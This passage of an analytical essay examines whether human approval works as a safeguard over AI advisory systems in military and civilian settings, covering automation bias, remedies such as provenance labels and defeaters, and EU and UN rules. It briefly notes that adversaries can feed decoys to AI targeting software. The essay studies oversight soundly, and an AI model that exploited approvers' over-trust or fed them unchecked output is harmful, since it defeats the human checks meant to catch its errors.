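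The officers had more time than those in the missile alarms. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so unless this one was close to port, taking a few hours to ask for the original manifest and intercepts would have done little harm. Boarding it by mistake could have led to a confrontation between two nuclear powers, so checking first would have been justified even if the report was fairly likely to be true. Officials did check, but only after aircraft had taken off.

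CNN doesn't explain what prompted the closer look. If commanders always trace the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though dangerously late. The military was lucky if the check happened only because one officer found the claim odd. One of CNN's sources said there had been other such cases. False reports that nobody examined closely could still be in circulation.

It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The difference may be small. A former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* describes the government's internal tools as mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Officials told CNN that parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

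### Agent Network

The Pentagon has been connecting more of its systems. Under a strategy that Hegseth announced in January 2026, it aims to give about three million military and civilian staff access to AI. In June it launched Agent Network. According to War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, this software continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and uses what it finds to generate options for commanders within seconds. People choose the targets. In August the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its internal AI platform for planning and logistics.

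In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system drew up plans in under a minute and 97% of them were viable, while human planners took about 19 minutes and 48% of theirs were viable. Such results make these systems attractive, but a single supplier had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, the trial lasted two weeks, and one operator called the results an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. "Viable" meant roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces. A plan to hit the Minab site could have passed that test, because whether missiles can reach a building does not depend on whether it is a school.

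The commentary in War on the Rocks supports using AI to make military headquarters smaller but warns that officers may trust polished output that they did not write and cannot easily check. An enemy could exploit that trust without hacking anything, by setting out decoys and false signals for the software to find. The commentary therefore recommends cutting the staff who produce information and keeping those with the experience to challenge it. However, the 2019 remark about the school came from someone examining imagery, so a headquarters that treated such work as routine production might lose the people most likely to notice a new fence.

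Agent Network's effect on errors like these will depend on what it reads and how much of each item's history it keeps. If it had existed in 2019 with access to the analyst's tool, it might have shown a planner the remark about the school. If it had scanned the military's systems in the spring of 2026, it might also have found the report on the Chinese ship and given a commander several options for intercepting the ship.

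## Whether human approval works as a safeguard

Organisations often deal with a fallible advisory system by requiring a person to approve each recommendation. Amazon, for example, has reportedly made senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*). The argument for approval is that people and software make different mistakes, so a person who reviews every recommendation will catch most of the software's errors.

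Human approval works as a safeguard only if four conditions hold. The approver must have time to examine the recommendation, have evidence independent of it, give that evidence due weight, and have both the authority and the incentive to refuse. If each condition holds for 90% of the wrong recommendations and the failures are unrelated, the approver will catch about 66% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one condition never holds, the approver will catch none except by luck.

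She will also reject some good advice. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those she catches, and r the share of correct recommendations she rejects. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, her approval does more good than harm when

e × c > (1 − e) × r

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the human approver catches 66% of those, her review does more good than harm only if she rejects less than about 3.5% of the correct ones. If only 1% are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.7%, so she must make fewer needless refusals as the software improves. These limits assume that a wrong approval is as bad as a wrong refusal. If it is ten times as bad, they are ten times higher.

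Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that keeping a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security". The danger is greatest when managers relax other standards because someone has to approve the result. If they accept software that is wrong 10% of the time and the approver catches 66% of its errors, the approver will miss errors in 3.4% of all recommendations. Software that is wrong 3% of the time would let through fewer errors even without an approver.

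### Time to examine the recommendation

Software can produce recommendations faster than anyone can check them. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Straits Times column describes a similar problem in offices. In an eight-month study at an American technology company, generative AI raised productivity but also brought mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions.

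Lack of time also affects who is to blame. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the officers who approved Lavender's targets had no reasonable chance to verify them, the resulting deaths came from misuse of the system, not from automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that officers had only seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. On either account, the commanders were better placed than the approving officers to fix the problem.

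The simplest remedy is to limit how many recommendations reach the approver. Suppose the tunnel software sends 60 an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, so the operator can check only 20. If she approves the other 40 unread, two-thirds of the errors will go unchecked. If the software may send only 20, the other 40 actions must wait. The organisation can reduce these delays by requiring her approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending drivers to an exit, and letting the software switch on the lights by itself.

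A limit doesn't help when a single decision has to be made in seconds. For military operations, Jovchevski and his co-authors describe team designs that place moral judgments at stages where someone has the time and knowledge to make them, including before the operation starts. The tunnel's managers could similarly decide in advance that the software may never recommend an exit whose sensors are disconnected. But managers writing a rule months earlier can't foresee everything that will happen on the night, and the rule will sometimes exclude the best exit.

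The operator can also take a minor, reversible step to gain time. She could stop traffic from entering the tunnel while she looks at the cameras, much as American bomber crews started their engines in 1980 while officers checked the warning. But every false alarm would then cause a traffic jam, and closing the entrance wouldn't help drivers already inside if they needed to leave at once.

### Evidence from outside the system

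An approver who sees only the system's own data can judge whether the recommendation follows from the data, but not whether the data are true. In the Minab case, the no-strike list depended on the same database as the target list, so comparing the two would probably not have revealed an error in the data.

The remedy is to give the person who checks the AI's advice separate data. The best evidence for this comes from the American missile alarms of 1979 and 1980, when direct sensor feeds showed that the warning displays were false. Those cases can't show how often the same check would delay the response to a real attack. Separate sensors also cost money to install and maintain, and an operator who waits for two of them to agree will miss more real fires.

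The operator can't tell which data are separate unless she knows what the software used, so she also needs provenance labels that stay with the information at each handover. The report on the Chinese ship's cargo could have included a line such as "identified by a chatbot from the manifest and intercepts; nobody has checked the originals". An officer who read that line would have known to ask for the originals before any aircraft took off.

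The evidence for such labels is encouraging but indirect. The fixed items that Sun and colleagues added to handover notes worked, but the readers were language models, and people may pay less attention. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that several news reports citing a single primary source convinced readers about as well as reports citing several different sources. Naming the source on a label may therefore not be enough, and the display may have to group the copies and count them as one.

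Labels also take time to write and read. If nearly every report is labelled "AI-assisted", readers will learn to skip the label, and if only a few are, readers may reject good reports because of it. A label that lists what someone has and hasn't checked would avoid some of these problems, but it would take longer to write.

### Giving the evidence its due weight

Some people let a machine go wrong even when they have independent evidence of the error. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times, even though they had a direct view through the windscreen.

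One remedy is to make people record their own judgment before they see the advice. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation about nuclear safety reviews, Stein (2026) argues that reviewers who routinely see an AI's output first gradually change how they review, in ways they can hardly notice. He warns of this as an emerging risk, and there is little direct evidence from nuclear reviews.

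*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) came closer to a test. Its 199 participants chose changes to meals with an AI's help. The researchers tried three ways of making people think before accepting a suggestion, including asking for their own answer first. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. An organisation that lets staff choose their own displays may therefore lose the benefit.

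People who record their own judgment first can still be swayed by a machine's advice. Participants in Holbrook's drone experiments committed to an answer first and still reversed most of the answers the robot disputed. Recording a judgment also takes time. Ten seconds for each of 200 recommendations adds up to 33 minutes of a shift, and in a forty-second emergency, ten seconds is a quarter of the time available. People who have recorded an answer may also defend it against correct advice.

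#### Explanations

Designers often add explanations, hoping that people will notice when the reasoning is bad. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Vered and colleagues (2023) in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made acceptance more likely. People may also rate reasoning more highly when they think it comes from a machine. In 1998, Dijkstra and colleagues showed 84 students identical reasoning, and the students judged it more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a human adviser.

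*Unveiling the hidden layer*, a 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, examined why explanations might backfire. In an online study, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave their own answer and could change it after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers had manipulated some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. Afterwards, all participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it was, and how responsible it was for the result.

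People who found the AI clearer switched to its answers more often, and the link was almost equally strong for right answers (0.174 in the researchers' statistical model) and wrong ones (0.173). The figure for wrong answers is the sum of two opposing effects. Clarity by itself was associated with fewer switches to wrong answers (−0.255). But people who found the AI clearer also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and together these beliefs were associated with more switches to wrong answers (+0.428).

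The researchers conclude that transparency can increase over-reliance. The conclusion is plausible, but they randomised who received explanations, not how clear people found the AI. They also asked for the ratings after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have rated it more highly to justify doing so.

The explanations had only a weak effect. A rough calculation from the published correlation suggests that people who received them gave up about 0.3 more correct answers each, out of 12 cars, than people who did not. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 fewer to 0.7 more, so explanations may have made no difference. The experiment is stronger evidence that people who feel well informed tend to follow the machine than that explanations cause mistakes. It still gives organisations good reason to test how explanations affect people when the recommendation is wrong, before relying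 on them as a safeguard. Reading explanations also takes time that the approver could spend on other evidence.

#### Questions and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and his co-authors propose two tools designed to slow people down. The first is a reflection machine, software that asks the user questions about a recommendation without making one itself. Before the tunnel operator sent drivers north, the machine might ask her, "If this recommendation were wrong, what would you expect the north camera to show?"

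The reflection machine could have biases of its own. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this risk is smaller because the machine asks questions instead of stating facts, and because designers can now keep language models closer to the subject. The first reason is only partly convincing, because questions also direct attention. An operator who has answered three questions about smoke may assume that she needn't think about the sensors.

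They concede that a reflection machine doesn't suit decisions that people must make within seconds, and that users may learn to answer its questions mechanically. They suggest that unpredictable follow-up questions could prevent this, but those would take more time. They cite research suggesting that such tools can strengthen critical thinking, but no trial in which a reflection machine reduced wrong approvals.

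The second tool is a defeater, a signal built into the system that gives the user a reason to doubt its recommendation. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the data behind the recommendation, such as a report that the northern sensors are disconnected. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different answer, such as the picture of smoke at the north exit. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for countering automation bias. In the tunnel, though, the undercutting message would be quicker to read and just as useful.

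Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment with panels of AI advisers comes closest to testing a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe the advice is wrong. When a single AI dissented, people were less likely to follow the majority's advice, whether it was good or bad.

Defeaters can also create a lot of work. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that a defeater appears for 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The operator will see 230 defeaters, of which only 40 concern real errors. If she rejects every recommendation that has one, she will avoid 40 errors but also reject 190 correct recommendations. If she investigates each for two minutes, she will need almost eight hours. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters would overload users or lead them to ignore the signals, and leave the question of how many to show for further research.

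#### Training with deliberate failures

Instructors can also let people experience the system's failures during training, before a failure has serious consequences. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though the training did not eliminate inadequate checking. The group was small, and more checking doesn't guarantee a better decision. In Manzey's later experiments, students opened the right readings and still followed the aid.

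The Straits Times column points to airlines, which teach pilots how their automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then to keep their skills. Such practice also addresses a slower problem that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, in which people who always follow a system lose the ability, and then the confidence, to judge without it. This training takes staff away from their normal work and must continue for as long as they use the system. Drills with too many failures may also teach people to reject good advice.

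### Authority and incentive to refuse

An operator with the formal right to refuse a system's recommendation may still approve one she is sure is wrong, because refusing brings paperwork and the risk of blame. Jovchevski and colleagues note that some organisations require a lengthy justification from anyone who departs from a system's advice, but none from those who follow it.

The way people assign blame may add to this pressure. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are the same. If the software acts unless the operator stops it, she may expect less blame for letting a mistake through, which looks like inaction, than for stopping a correct action. Requiring her to press a button before anything happens might make approval feel more like her own decision, but it would also delay every correct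 action.

An organisation could make the two choices take equal effort by asking for a one-line reason for each. Matschak and colleagues propose a similar measure, a display that asks users to justify changing their first answer to match the AI's, but they did not test it. The delay is modest for a loan officer but serious for a tunnel operator, who might have to speak her reasons into a recorder or give them after the event. The experiments on holding people accountable also had mixed results.

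#### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can protect the organisation more than the public if an approver is likely to take the blame whatever she does. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, called this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Elish wrote, in a passage quoted by The Straits Times, that a human in an automated system may similarly be the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

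A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 partly supports this idea. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle. Federal investigators found that the car's software had failed to classify her correctly, that Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while the computer was driving, and that the company supervised its safety drivers poorly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. However, she had been looking at her phone instead of watching the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat.

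The main objection to relieving approvers of blame is that they may stop paying attention. Matschak and colleagues cite research showing that people examine evidence more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision. In their own experiment, participants who held the AI more responsible for the outcome abandoned more correct answers (a correlation of 0.32), though they too answered the question about responsibility after the task.

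Making people responsible for what they could control can address both concerns. If the north camera was working and the tunnel operator had time to look at it, she should answer for not looking. If a crew had disconnected the sensors without telling her, the manager who allowed this should answer for it. To tell these cases apart, investigators need a log of what was on her screen and when. Someone has to pay for that log, and staff may resent it as surveillance.

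Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that an error by an approver who merely defers is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine with openly delegated authority, because the person was kept there to judge each case. The harm to the people in the tunnel is the same either way, but open delegation makes it clear that nobody is checking, so managers have a reason to add other safeguards.

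### What current rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

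These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety laws. The listed uses include safety functions in road traffic and the sorting of emergency calls, so the 2027 date would probably apply to the tunnel software. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

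The Act addresses the approver's authority more directly than the time or evidence she has. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. Skitka warned her students that the aid was imperfect, but they still followed most of its wrong recommendations. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This should help most when the two people have different evidence.

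Other parts of the Act touch on links between systems, which Article 14 does not cover. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interacting with other systems, and providers must describe in their technical documentation how a system interacts with other AI. Neither provision requires anyone to tell the tunnel operator that two of her alarms rely on the same sensor.

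Nearly 60 countries supported the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration has no specific provision on errors that pass from one system to another.

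Negotiations on autonomous weapons have gone into more detail. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a United Nations group of governmental experts, says that states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". It also calls for training, understandable displays, realistic tests, and limits on how long, where and how often a weapon may attack by itself.

But the draft covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Software such as Maven, which recommends targets but cannot fire at them, is outside this definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the final talks in September 2026, the chair later said that a system's capabilities matter, rather than its purpose or primary function. That reading may include more weapons, such as a Patriot battery whose crew approves each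 launch, because the battery also has an automatic mode.

The group adopted its final text overnight on 4–5 September. The text is not binding, and the United States had sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In the same session as the chair's remarks, Turkey said the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control.

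Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version kept the requirement for human judgment and control but dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In a statement during the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) had also asked states to keep the measures against bias. It did not later list those measures among the deletions, but the clause on automation bias may still have been removed. The chair's summary, in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" without naming automation bias.

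The December draft treats a weapon as an integrated combination of parts, so its rules would apply to links inside a single weapon system. It has no clause on separate systems that feed or copy one another. Of the terms states deleted in September, traceability came closest to a rule on provenance, because it could have required armed forces to record which data and software were used to select a target.

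States can still add such a rule. On 21 November, they gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But unless states also widen the definition, a rule on provenance would not cover a target list that software recommends and an officer approves.
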